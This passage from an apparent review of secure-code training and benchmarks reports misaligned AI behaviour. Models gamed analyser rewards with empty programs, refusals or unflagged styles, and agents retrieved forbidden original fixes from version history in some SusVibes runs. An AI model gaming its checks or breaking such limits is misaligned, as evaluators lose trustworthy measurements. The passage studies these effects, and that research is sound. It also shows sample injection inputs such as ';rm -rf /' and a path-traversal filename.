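subprocess.run("ls " + folder, shell=True)     # vulnerable, flagged
subprocess.run(["sh", "-c", "ls " + folder])   # vulnerable, not flagged
subprocess.run(["ls", "--", folder])           # secure
```

The `sh -c` line starts a shell by name, so `;rm -rf /` still runs as a command. The secure line passes the folder name as a separate argument, and `--` marks the end of the options for `ls`.

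Suppose the untrained model writes the flagged line in 60 of 100 attempts and each of the other two lines in 20. The reward is 0 for the flagged line and 1 for the other two, so it doesn't favour the secure line over the `sh -c` line. If training eliminates the flagged line and the others grow in proportion, each ends up at 50%. The share of programs counted as secure then rises from 40% to 100% under the analyser, but from 20% to 50% under an exploit test.

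The gain in this example is real but much smaller than the rise in the analyser's score. Its size depends on how often the model already wrote the secure line. If only 5 of the 40 unflagged programs had been secure at the start, the analyser's score would still rise to 100%, but the exploit test would show a rise from 5% to only 12.5%.

A model can also satisfy a checker by giving it no code to flag. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code, cites a model that learned to write empty programs or comments when its reward measured only code quality.

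### SecCoderX and the single-weakness judge

SecCoderX, the reinforcement learning method of Wu and colleagues, gets its security reward from a language-model judge. The full reward for an attempt is

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

The format score is 1 if the code has the expected formatting. As described earlier, the security score is 2 or 0, the length score is 1, −0.5 or −2, and the score for similarity to the model's answer before training ranges from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted attempt that is judged secure, with an acceptable length and a similarity of 0.8, gets 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. If the judge finds a flaw in it, both terms that contain the security score are zero and the total is 2.

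The judge learned from examples of well over a hundred weakness types, but during SecCoderX training its prompt names only the type that the task is meant to provoke. Suppose a task is meant to provoke SQL injection and the model writes this:

```python
def save_file(db, owner, name, data):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO files (owner, name) VALUES (?, ?)", (owner, name))
    with open("/srv/files/" + name, "wb") as f:
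        f.write(data)
```

The function passes the values separately from the database command, so a correct judge finds no SQL injection and the attempt can earn the full 7.6. But a visitor who uploads a file called `../../etc/cron.d/job` may be able to write to a system folder. A program that also rejected such names would get no extra security reward. In a group of four attempts, two might have SQL injection, one might be this function, and one might be safe against both flaws. If the last two were equally similar to the old answer, both would have an advantage of +1, and training would reinforce them equally.

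Wu and colleagues chose this narrow question because it makes the judge more accurate. On their detection benchmarks, naming the weakness type raised the share of flagged samples that were vulnerable from 54% to 59%, and the share of vulnerable samples the judge caught from 79% to 81%. On each task, the model therefore gets a somewhat clearer signal about the intended flaw, but no signal about any others. Other tasks may train it against some of those, but weaknesses outside the 24 types on the training list never affect the reward.

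The reward signal is noisy even for the intended flaw. If half the benchmark samples are vulnerable, these accuracy figures imply that the judge would pass about 44% of the secure samples and 19% of the vulnerable ones. This favours secure code on average, but a model could also raise its reward by writing in a style that the judge rarely flags. The judge may do better on the programs that SecCoderX's models write than on these benchmarks, which contain many subtle flaws from real projects.

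Because of the product in the formula, exceeding a length limit lowers the reward more than it did under the plain sum used earlier. If an original answer has 20 lines and a secure version keeps its whole structure but grows to 30 lines, the secure version gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. At 31 lines, it would be more than 50% longer than the original, so its length score would drop from 1 to −2 and its reward would be 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 2 = −7, compared with 2 for leaving the flaw in place.

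### PurpCode and CodeGuru

PurpCode depends on its checker even more, because CodeGuru helped select the training tasks as well as scoring the answers. Liu and colleagues gathered 91,974 pieces of Python code from a vulnerability database, open datasets and a language model, and kept the 7,288 with a confirmed flaw. About 58,000 of the 91,974 were translations from other languages, mainly C and C++, and CodeGuru confirmed a flaw in only 3% of those. Many memory errors would have disappeared in translation, but the selection also excluded flaws that CodeGuru couldn't recognise.

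CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python, and some of their rules rarely come up in public code. For these, Liu and colleagues gave the model DeepSeek-R1 each rule's documentation and told it to write code that CodeGuru would flag. Together with examples generated from MITRE's descriptions, this produced 2,485 confirmed flaws and extended the training data to cover 16 more detectors. DeepSeek-R1 also turned the flawed programs into tasks likely to provoke the same flaws.

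PurpCode's first stage, rule learning, is supervised. To create the examples for it, a model answered each task up to eight times. The prompt contained the relevant rules, good and bad code and, in some cases, an analyser's error messages. It also warned that static analysers would check all code. Answers that passed the checks became training examples, with only a short safety reminder in place of the rules.

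In the second stage, reinforcement learning, CodeGuru scored the model's own attempts. Giving refusals only 0.8 gave the model less reason to satisfy CodeGuru by writing no code, but it could still do so with insecure code. For example, CodeGuru flags `open(path, "wb").write(data)` because the file may stay open after an error. Such resource leaks are among the most common flaws in the training data. The upload function above avoids the leak with its `with` block, but it still lets a visitor choose where the file goes. A rule against path traversal catches this only if the analyser can tell that the file name comes from outside the program.

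Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to measure the effect of each stage, and compared it with a SafeCoder version. One of their benchmarks, CyberSecEval from Meta's Purple Llama project, has programming tasks that tend to provoke insecure code. They replaced its pattern-based detector with CodeGuru, which they considered more accurate, so the checker used in training also produced the test scores. CodeLMSec is a similar benchmark that uses CodeQL. The red-team prompts came from university teams that had tried to make a smaller PurpCode model write insecure code.

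| Test and checker | Untrained | SafeCoder | PurpCode, rule learning only | PurpCode, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (CodeGuru) | 64.9% | 74.4% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| Red-team prompts (CodeGuru) | 47.9% | 67.9% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | 39.6% | 97.9% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python only (correct and secure) | 48% | 20% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning with a reward from CodeGuru raised the CodeQL score from 54.7% to 98.4%, so the gain carried over from one analyser to another. It made no difference on CWEval, where the model solved 13 of the 25 Python tasks correctly and securely both before and after this stage. The untrained model solved 12. A test this small could easily miss a gain of 10 points, but a gain close to the 43.7 points measured with CodeQL would have been obvious.

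SafeCoder's results are a reason to distrust the CodeQL score. It reached almost the same 97.9% but solved only 5 of the 25 CWEval tasks. This SafeCoder model also answered only 26% of harmless requests that sounded malicious, and a refusal contains no code for an analyser to flag. PurpCode answered 98% of them. It also solved slightly more problems than the untrained model on one ordinary programming benchmark and slightly fewer on another. Refusals and lost programming ability are therefore unlikely to explain PurpCode's flat CWEval result.

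In the SecPI paper, Wang and colleagues measured a correct-and-secure rate of only 30.9% for PurpCode on CWEval. The PurpCode models score much higher, from 77% to 98%, on CyberSecEval and CodeLMSec, where an analyser checks the code. Part of this gap exists because CWEval also requires the code to work, and part may come from the four languages that PurpCode's secure-coding training left out. Without a score for the starting model, we can't tell whether training raised the rate.

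Liu and colleagues also report that PurpCode, whose secure-coding training was in Python, improved in security in every language they tested on CyberSecEval, including C++, Java, PHP and Rust. These scores again come from static analysis, and the Python results show that such scores can be a poor measure of whether code is exploitable, so they are weak evidence that the training carried over to other languages.

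### ProSec on CyberSecEval and CWEval

Xu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PROSEC*, used an analyser to build pairs for preference training. A language model first rewrites ordinary programming tasks so that a particular weakness is likely to arise. The model being trained answers them, and the analyser picks out vulnerable answers. The same model then revises each of these with the help of the analyser's report, and a revision that passes becomes the preferred answer. The loss is a variant of the DPO loss:

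loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(s|x) / |s| − log π(v|x) / |v| ] − γ )

Here |s| and |v| are the lengths of the secure and vulnerable answers in tokens, and γ is the margin by which the secure answer should score higher. Unlike DPO's formula, this one doesn't include a frozen copy of the starting model, so it doesn't directly limit how far the model drifts. To preserve programming ability, ProSec adds pairs for ordinary tasks, which train the model to prefer its normal answer to the security fix.

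Without enough of these ordinary pairs, the analyser's score becomes misleading, because a model can score well while solving few programming problems. When Xu and colleagues used only a tenth of the pairs, the analyser flagged about 6% of the model's programs, but the model solved only 12% to 15% of ordinary programming problems. When they used 70% of the pairs, the analyser flagged 26% to 31% of programs, and the model solved 45% to 47% of the problems.

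With the pairs in the training data, the share of flagged code on CyberSecEval fell from 50.6% to 33.5% for Phi-3-mini and from 52.0% to 26.0% for CodeLlama-7B. However, Xu and colleagues chose the training answers with an analyser from earlier work that includes CyberSecEval, so the training and the test probably used nearly the same checker.

Wu and colleagues tested ProSec, SafeCoder and SecCoderX on both CyberSecEval and CWEval, neither of which uses SecCoderX's judge. They also measured functionality. On CWEval, this is the average share of functional tests that the code passes. On CyberSecEval, which has no such tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how well each program met the task's requirements. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the results were:

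| Training | CyberSecEval: secure | CyberSecEval: functionality | CWEval: secure | CWEval: functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 54.3% | 33.6% | 60.2% |
| ProSec (preference) | 69.3% | 25.7% | 27.4% | 48.6% |
| SafeCoder (supervised) | 67.9% | 39.4% | 19.5% | 41.3% |
| SecCoderX (reinforcement learning) | 69.4% | 56.5% | 38.7% | 56.1% |

On CyberSecEval, all three methods raised the security score by a similar amount, 6 to 8 points. On CWEval, only SecCoderX raised it. The results were similar for two other models, CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Every method raised the CyberSecEval score on both models, but ProSec and SafeCoder lowered the CWEval score on both. SecCoderX raised the CWEval score from 32.8% to 42.0% on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but by only one task on CodeLlama-7B.

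ProSec may have been at a disadvantage on the 7B model. ProSec's training data should come from the target model's own mistakes, but no ProSec version of the 7B model was available, so Wu and colleagues trained one on data made for CodeLlama. This can't be the whole explanation, since ProSec also lowered CodeLlama's CWEval score from 23.5% to 16.0%.

Some of the drops may be larger than they look. ProSec's published CWEval score on the 3B model is 14.56%, which matches 15 of 103 tasks, but the benchmark has 119 tasks and no whole number of them gives that percentage. Tasks without usable output may have been left out of the count. If they are counted as failures, the score is 12.6%.

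### Broken code as another explanation

CWEval scores could have fallen even if the code didn't become less secure, because ProSec and SafeCoder also produced working code less often, and the two benchmarks treat broken code differently. A program that crashes usually fails CWEval's tests, but CyberSecEval's detector may not flag anything in it. More broken code would therefore lower the CWEval score and could raise the CyberSecEval score, even if the working programs were as secure as before.

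Wu and colleagues report an effective safety rate, which is the average functionality score of all programs, with insecure programs counted as zero. Dividing it by the share of secure programs gives the average functionality of the programs counted as secure. For the untrained 7B model, this is 98% on CWEval but only 52% on CyberSecEval, so CyberSecEval's "secure" programs include many that don't do what the task asks. After ProSec training, the CyberSecEval average fell to 23%.

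To find out whether working code became more secure, one can divide the effective safety rate by the functionality score of all programs:

secure share ≈ effective safety rate / functionality

This is only approximate because programs get partial credit for functionality. The results are:

| Training | CodeLlama-7B, CWEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, CWEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CWEval | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CyberSecEval |
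|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| ProSec | 50% | 48% | 51% | 63% |
| SafeCoder | 43% | 41% | 39% | 62% |
| SecCoderX | 40% | 61% | 61% | 66% |

After ProSec training, the 7B model's effective safety rate on CWEval fell from 32.9% to 25.0%, mostly because the model produced more broken code. If the share of working code that was secure had stayed the same, the loss of functionality alone would have lowered the rate to 26.6%, which accounts for 6.3 of the 7.9 points lost. Averaged over the three models, 50% of working code was secure both before and after training, despite gains of 8 to 13 points on CyberSecEval.

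The 14-billion-parameter experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the explanation that ProSec hurts CWEval scores mainly when it damages programming ability. They also trained a ProSec version, with help from a member of the ProSec team. It solved slightly more ordinary programming problems than the original model, and its CWEval result rose from 12 to 14 of the 25 Python tasks. By contrast, the 7B version that Wu and colleagues trained solved 60% of ordinary problems on one benchmark, down from 80%.

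SafeCoder's falls are harder to explain this way. On CodeLlama, its secure share hardly changed, close to what Peng and colleagues found when they retested it. But on the two Qwen models, the secure share fell by 10 and 16 points. For the 7B model, the same calculation on CyberSecEval gives a rise from 59% to 62%. So even after adjusting for broken code, the two checkers give opposite results on whether SafeCoder made this model's working code more secure.

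SecCoderX did better, although its gain also shrank. Working code from both Qwen models became more secure, but working code from CodeLlama became less secure. Averaged over the three models, the effective safety rate rose by 4.4 points on CyberSecEval and by about a third as much, 1.5 points, on CWEval's exploit tests. The CWEval gain amounts to less than two tasks per model, and each model attempted each task only once.

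The judge's reward seems to be responsible for SecCoderX's improvement on the 7B model. The share of secure code, averaged over the two benchmarks, was 47.6% before training and 54.0% after training with the full reward. When Wu and colleagues removed only the security part of the reward, the share after training was 48.1%. A reward from a language-model judge can thus produce gains that other checkers also detect, but the evidence that these gains extend to exploit tests comes mainly from two related Qwen models.

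### How far analysers overstate security

Tessa and colleagues compared checkers on the output of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, none of which trains a code model with a security reward. They used Python tasks with tests for both functionality and security. For SafeCoder, CodeQL rated 64.8% of the expected programs as secure, but only 3.0% passed the tests. For PromSec, the figures were 98.5% and 13.3%. Across the three methods, CodeQL overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. Between 37% and 60% of the programs didn't work, which CodeQL doesn't check. Rewording the prompts generally lowered the methods' results.

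The exact factors are unreliable because the paper's figures conflict. A stricter count requires code to pass CodeQL, the analyser Bandit and GPT-4o as well as the tests. It should give lower rates than the tests alone, but for SafeCoder it gives 10.2%, compared with 3.0% for the tests alone. Using 10.2% lowers CodeQL's overstatement for SafeCoder from a factor of 21 to 6. This part of the study also has no results for the models without the security methods, so it shows that analysers overstate how secure the code is, but not how much they overstate an improvement.

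Kadam provides that baseline in a re-evaluation that includes reinforcement learning. Two Gemma 4 models, with 31 and 26 billion parameters, were trained with a reward for code that passed its tests and produced no findings from a set of analysers. Each trained model then made four attempts at a task, and the best was selected using a ranking based on public tests and the same analysers. The untrained models also got four attempts, ranked the same way, so the comparison isolates the effect of training.

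| Model and method | Programs with a security issue | CWEval, correct and secure | BaxBench, correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, untrained, one attempt | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% |
| 31B, untrained, best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% |
| 31B, reinforcement learning, best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 38.2% |
| 26B, untrained, one attempt | 48.7% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| 26B, untrained, best of four | 38.3% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
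| 26B, reinforcement learning, best of four | 28.9% | 53.2% | 38.5% |

The issue counts come from SonarQube, a tool that also imports reports from the analysers used in the reward. By this measure, reinforcement learning cut the share of programs with a security issue by 8 percentage points for the larger model and 9 for the smaller one, well beyond the 3-to-4-point margin of error. The changes on CWEval and BaxBench were all within the margins of error, and one was negative. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training with the same analysers showed a similar pattern.

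The pattern view predicts this result for a new checker. Broken code isn't the only problem, since this reward required working code and the gain still didn't appear in exploit tests. The experiment can't rule out a small improvement. CWEval's margin of error is 7 to 8 points, although the BaxBench results make a gain of more than about 5 points unlikely. The reward also covered general code quality, so one aimed only at security might improve security more.

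A broader comparison by Kadam tested 29 published security techniques, including prompting, retrieval and training, on the 31B model. Compared with choosing the best of about four ordinary attempts, 23 techniques led to fewer detections on CyberSecEval, but only 6 had a higher correct-and-secure rate on CWEval. These counts don't account for the margin of error, and most of the trained models were at a disadvantage because they made only one attempt per task. That disadvantage applies to both benchmarks, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 23 and 6.

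Analyser findings are much more informative when nobody has optimised the code to reduce them. Across thirteen current models, Kadam found that models that were better at programming wrote code with fewer security issues and did better on CWEval. Programming ability correlated at −0.97 with issues and 0.95 with CWEval performance, so the two security measures must have an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 with each other. Training against an analyser can break this correlation, because it directly reduces findings whether or not the model gets better at preventing attacks.

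## Repository tasks and coding agents

Most of the tests so far asked for one short function, and the description usually pointed to the risk. If a function has to run a command on a folder name from a visitor, a model that looks for flaws can easily find the risk. An agent that adds a feature to an existing project may have to work out what needs protecting from files that the request never mentions. It also has to put the new code in the right place and keep the rest of the project working, and many attempts fail at this before security matters.

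Agents that build whole applications make even more of these decisions themselves. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly deployed web applications that agents had written almost entirely, and found at least one vulnerability in 91% of them. One of the main problems was broken access control, where a program fails to check whether a user may see or change something. Whether a page needs such a check depends on what the application is for, so it may be impossible to tell from that page's code alone.

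### SusVibes

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests in real Python projects. The projects average 236,000 lines of code in 1,186 files. Each task is based on a vulnerability that the project's developers introduced and later fixed. Zhao and colleagues took the version just before the fix and had one agent delete the vulnerable feature. Another agent then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning the flaw. The reference solution averages 175 lines, and the security fix touches about 30 lines.

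On average, 67 hidden tests check that the feature works, and three or four more from the original fix check that the flaw is gone. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the developers' vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. They also read every security test and rewrote those that required details of the original fix.

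One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The agent has to write the function that checks a password against its stored, scrambled form. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that, in outline, does this:

```python
def verify_password(password, stored):
    if password is None or not is_password_usable(stored):
        return False
    return get_hasher(stored).verify(password, stored)
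```

The flaw is the early `return False`, which makes the function return immediately for accounts with no usable password. Django takes longer to respond when a username doesn't exist, so an attacker can time the responses to find out which usernames are real. The secure version runs a dummy password check before returning. Both versions return the correct result, and an agent can't determine why the delay matters without information about how the rest of the login process behaves.

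An agent may need to read a lot of code before it can make a secure change. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) describes a successful case in Home Assistant, a home automation program, where the agent had to make an error log available over the web. The developers' original version served the log as an ordinary static file. Claude Fable 5.1 spent 38 turns reading before its first edit. It read the project's login and file-serving code, noticed that static files skip the login check, and put the log behind a page that requires a login.

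### Why naming the weakness helps so little

If the habit view is right, an agent should do well if something gets it to look for flaws. Zhao and colleagues tried two prompts on Claude 4 Sonnet. One had the agent first pick the relevant weakness types from a list, much as SecPI teaches models to do, and the other named the correct type.

| Prompt | Working | Correct and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
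| General security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks the weakness types | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Prompt names the correct type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Even when the prompt included the correct weakness type, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were insecure. When the agent chose the types itself, it picked about seven per task, although on average only one applied. It picked 67% of the correct types on tasks it solved securely and 56% on tasks where its code worked but was insecure.

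In the SecureVibe study, Wang and colleagues got a similar result when they tested increasingly detailed hints. Naming the weakness type barely helped, while describing concrete attack inputs and the correct response to them helped much more. They conclude that the hard part is working out how a general type of weakness threatens the specific code at hand. Their analysis of 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with this. Passing the security tests had a correlation of 0.47 with adding a protection against the relevant flaw. The correlation with adding any kind of security protection was −0.12, too close to zero to mean much. An agent can therefore habitually consider security and still fail to protect against the relevant flaw.

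Insecure code already in a project can also make an agent's code less secure. Vechev (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects, with secure surrounding code in one version and insecure code in the other. The average gap in results between the two reached 35.4%. In 96 tasks that added a new web backend next to existing ones, insecure existing backends lowered the correct-and-secure rate by only 3.4%. When asked to explain their choices, the agents reported following other code in the project in 76.5% of cases and recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9%. This supports the habit view's premise that models have security knowledge they don't use. But it also suggests why training on isolated functions might not carry over, since those tasks don't teach a model to depart from insecure code nearby.

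### Current models on SusVibes

The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on SusVibes tasks. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, gives the results as of September 2026:

| Model | Agent program | Working | Correct and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
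| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |

Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are well ahead of their predecessors on security as well as function. We can't tell from the table how much of the security improvement comes from security training, because the newer models are also better at programming.

These scores leave out solutions that an agent looked up or remembered. The projects are public, so the original fix is often online, in the project's version history or in the model's pretraining data. Including remembered fixes would raise Opus 5's correct-and-secure rate from 32.4% to 46.4%. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), an earlier audit of the leaderboard, attributed 137 of 182 confirmed cases to memory. Some solutions reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word.

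Agents also often look up the answer. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,174 SusVibes runs whose prompts forbade retrieving the original code. Agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of the runs, and one model did so in up to 40%, mostly by reading the version history. Training that makes an agent more persistent could therefore raise its score just because the agent finds the answer more often.

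The program that runs the model also affects the results. Fable 5 has a correct-and-secure rate of 19.6% in Claude Code, but *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29% for the same model in Cursor. Timeouts probably account for part of this gap, but it is larger than most of the gains from security training described below. The training studies all ran their models only in mini-swe-agent, a simple program of this kind.

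### How SecureVibe trains an agent

SecureVibe, from September 2026, combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and tests the trained model on weakness types outside its training list. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B on two task sets. AutoBaxBench has 560 tasks in the BaxBench format, made from 40 new application scenarios in 14 frameworks. PatchEval-Gen has 200 feature requests in existing Go, JavaScript and Python projects. The team made these requests with the SusVibes method and removed any vulnerability that also appears in SusVibes.

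For the supervised stage, a larger model, MiniMax M2.7, made 20 attempts at each of 240 tasks. Wang and colleagues kept the successful ones as examples of four kinds of work:

| Training task | What the agent receives | What counts as success | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality-focused coding | The feature request and a general reminder | Code that works and is secure | 505 |
| Security-focused coding | The request and a description of the weakness | Code that works and is secure | 938 |
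| Security planning | The request and a list of possible weakness types | Naming the types that apply | 95 |
| Security testing | The request and the actual weakness | A test that tells vulnerable code from secure code | 110 |

Reinforcement learning starts from the supervised model. The agent makes several attempts at a task, functional and security tests check each one, and the reward depends on how far the attempt got:

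| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code change submitted | −1 |
| The change can't be applied to the project | −0.75 |
| The feature doesn't work | −0.5 |
| The feature works but is insecure | 0.5 |
| The feature works and is secure | 1 |

The algorithm is GRPO, as in PurpCode, which scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. Suppose three of eight attempts don't work, four work but are insecure, and one works and is secure. The mean reward is 0.19 and the standard deviation is 0.56, so the advantage is +1.46 for the secure attempt, +0.56 for each insecure one and −1.24 for each one that doesn't work. Because the insecure attempts have a positive advantage, the update makes them more likely. If all eight attempts had worked and only one had been secure, the secure attempt would have an advantage of +2.65 and each insecure one −0.38.

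If we leave aside attempts with no usable change, an insecure attempt gets a negative advantage only when the group has more than twice as many secure attempts as failed ones. Before training, about 40% of the model's attempts at PatchEval-Gen tasks failed the functional tests and 13% were secure, so most groups would fall far short of that ratio. This reward therefore trains the agent to get the feature working first, and it discourages insecure code only on tasks the agent can already do reliably.

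The hint-guided version adds a signal that doesn't depend on the outcome. A copy of the model acts as a teacher. It reads the same task along with detailed security hints, including attack inputs and the secure response to them, which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote with access to the hidden security tests. The agent works without the hints. At every token it writes, training compares its probabilities with the teacher's:

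loss = Σ D( teacher's probabilities given task, hints and text so far , agent's probabilities given task and text so far )

D measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the sum runs over all tokens in the attempt. For example, an agent about to save an uploaded file might give a probability of 0.2 to code that checks the file name. If the teacher, whose hints mention path traversal, gives that code 0.9, training moves the agent toward 0.9 even if the attempt later fails. This version also keeps the reward from the table above, so comparing it with the reward-only version tests whether the hints help beyond the reward.

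### Secure examples are not enough

Wang and colleagues first tested the models on 100 PatchEval-Gen tasks and 420 AutoBaxBench tasks, averaging the results over three runs. Besides the full recipe, they tried supervised training on secure solutions alone, and supervised training on a mixture of coding examples that was about as large as the full set but had no planning or testing exercises.

| Training | PatchEval-Gen: working | PatchEval-Gen: correct and secure | AutoBaxBench: working | AutoBaxBench: correct and secure |
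|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% | 48.1% | 27.9% |
| Mixture of coding examples | 54.7% | 10.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| All four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| All four tasks, then reward | 60.7% | 14.0% | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| All four tasks, then reward and hints | 60.0% | 15.3% | 46.8% | 32.9% |

Training on secure solutions alone made the agent's code less secure in existing projects. More of the code worked, but the secure share fell from 23% to 15%. On AutoBaxBench, the same training raised the correct-and-secure rate by 9 points. Most of that gain came from better programming, since the secure share rose only from 55% to 58%.

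Planning and testing exercises improved the results. With all four training tasks, the correct-and-secure rate was 2.7 points higher on PatchEval-Gen and 8.2 points higher on AutoBaxBench than with the plain mixture. But the supervised model still scored slightly below the untrained one on PatchEval-Gen. The largest improvement over the untrained model on that benchmark came from combining reward and hints, and was 2 points, or two tasks in 100.

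Even these last two rows may be too favourable. The 520 tasks are described as held out in the paper, but according to an appendix, reinforcement learning used "the remaining 100 and 420 instances". Those numbers match the test set exactly, so the reward and hint stages were probably trained on the tasks in this table. SusVibes and BaxBench are better tests because neither was used in training.

### SecureVibe on unseen weakness types

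On BaxBench as a whole, SecureVibe raised the correct-and-secure rate by up to 6.9 points. To measure transfer to held-out types, Wang and colleagues picked out the tasks with a CWE number that appears in neither training collection. These are 78 of the SusVibes tasks, with 48 unseen numbers between them, and 140 of the BaxBench tasks, with only three: log injection (CWE-117), uncontrolled resource consumption (CWE-400) and dangerous file uploads (CWE-434). The percentages in the paper convert to these counts:

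| Model | SusVibes: working, of 78 | SusVibes: correct and secure | BaxBench: working, of 140 | BaxBench: correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| Supervised | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Supervised, then reward | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| Supervised, then reward and hints | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

The number of correct and secure solutions rose in every case, but so did the number of working solutions. On SusVibes, the share of working solutions that were secure was 37.5% for the untrained model, 46% after training with the reward, and 50% after training with both the reward and hints. On BaxBench, this share rose from 34% to 45% with the reward alone but stayed at 34% with both.

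These shares help separate gains in security from gains in programming skill. If the secure share on SusVibes had stayed at 37.5%, about 10 of the reward-trained model's 26 working solutions would have been secure. Better programming therefore accounts for roughly four of its six additional successes, and better security for two. For the model with hints, about five additional successes come from better programming and four from better security. On BaxBench, better security accounts for about six of the reward-trained model's ten additional successes and none of the four gained by the model with hints. These splits are approximate because a model that solves more tasks also solves different ones.

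Someone who accepts every change that passes the functional tests would accept more insecure code after training. On SusVibes, the number of working but insecure solutions rose from 10 to 14 with the reward and to 15 with hints. On BaxBench, it rose from 29 to 30 with the reward and to 37 with hints.

Wang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0117 for the security gain from hints on SusVibes. An exact test gives this value if the trained agent gained ten tasks and lost one. This is decent evidence that the correct-and-secure rate improved. But the agent also solved 14 more tasks, so it isn't evidence that a larger share of its correct solutions were secure. The paper reports no p-value for the net gain of six tasks with the reward. It would be 0.031 at best, if the agent lost none of its earlier successes, and 0.070 if it lost one.

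Reinforcement learning itself had an even smaller effect, because the supervised stage had already produced part of the gain. Compared with the supervised model, it added two correct and secure solutions on SusVibes (2.6 percentage points) and six on BaxBench (4.3 points). A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The six on BaxBench are somewhat more convincing, but the 140 tasks are probably ten scenarios repeated in 14 frameworks, so they are not 140 independent observations.

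The BaxBench tasks also test more than the unseen types. According to the paper's overview, all 392 of them involve error and exception handling, as do all 560 tasks in AutoBaxBench. A solution on the "unseen" list therefore has to avoid a flaw that the agent trained on extensively, and Wang and colleagues found that the reward helped with exception handling on BaxBench. Some or all of the ten additional successes could come from better exception handling. Results for log injection, resource consumption and file uploads alone would show whether they do. SusVibes has less of this problem because 71 of the 78 tasks involve only unseen types.

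On both benchmarks, a weakness type counts as "unseen" if its exact number was not in the training data, so the agent may have trained on a closely related flaw. The agent also trained on tasks in the same format as each benchmark, using AutoBaxBench for BaxBench and PatchEval-Gen for SusVibes. Knowing how to set up a BaxBench application and what kind of request to expect in SusVibes probably explains some of the increase in working code. But some of the improvement is more general, because the share of tasks the agent solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software tasks, also rose from 60.9% to between 63.4% and 65.0%. The study had no control rewarded only for working code, so it is unclear how much the security tests themselves contributed.

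Another possible problem is that agents look up fixes instead of writing them. The team noticed that agents often searched online for the original patches in SusVibes, so they prohibited online retrieval through git, the version-control program. This removes one source of inflated scores, but an agent could still read a fix in a local copy of the project's history, which was the most common route in the AuraForge audit. Retrieval would distort the comparison only if training changed how often agents did it.

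These results fit a weak form of the habit view. After training, the agent became somewhat more secure on flaws whose type numbers were not in the training data, and it planned and tested for security more often. But at least half of its working solutions in the unseen-type tests were still insecure, and the training data included closely related types, so the similarity view could also explain the improvement.

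### Reward density

The reward worked better than the hints on BaxBench but worse on SusVibes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how often the agent succeeded during training. On AutoBaxBench, about 30% of attempts earned the full reward for working and secure code, compared with 15% on PatchEval-Gen.

The agent can learn to prefer secure code from a group of attempts only if at least one of them is secure. Suppose every attempt succeeds independently with the average probability. The chance that a group of eight contains no secure attempt is then

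0.70⁸ = 5.8% on AutoBaxBench

0.85⁸ = 27.2% on PatchEval-Gen

An appendix mentions groups of four attempts, for which the figures are 24% and 52%. The true figures are probably higher, because success is concentrated in the easier tasks and the agent may never solve some of the others securely. If only some of a group's attempts work and none are secure, training reinforces the working, insecure ones. If all the attempts work and none are secure, they get the same reward, and SecureVibe drops the group.

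Hints avoid this problem because the teacher's probabilities provide a signal in every attempt, but that signal depends on the quality of the hints. For example, the hints for path traversal were unusually detailed, and the hint-trained agent did better on that flaw than the agent trained with the reward alone.

This explanation is plausible, and it matters for transfer because the weakness types a model most needs to learn are the ones it rarely gets right. But the evidence for it is thin. AutoBaxBench and PatchEval-Gen also differ in languages, weakness types and kind of work, so reward density is only one of several possible causes. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by training on two sets of PatchEval-Gen tasks that cover the same weaknesses but differ in how often the agent succeeds.

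### Other training for larger tasks

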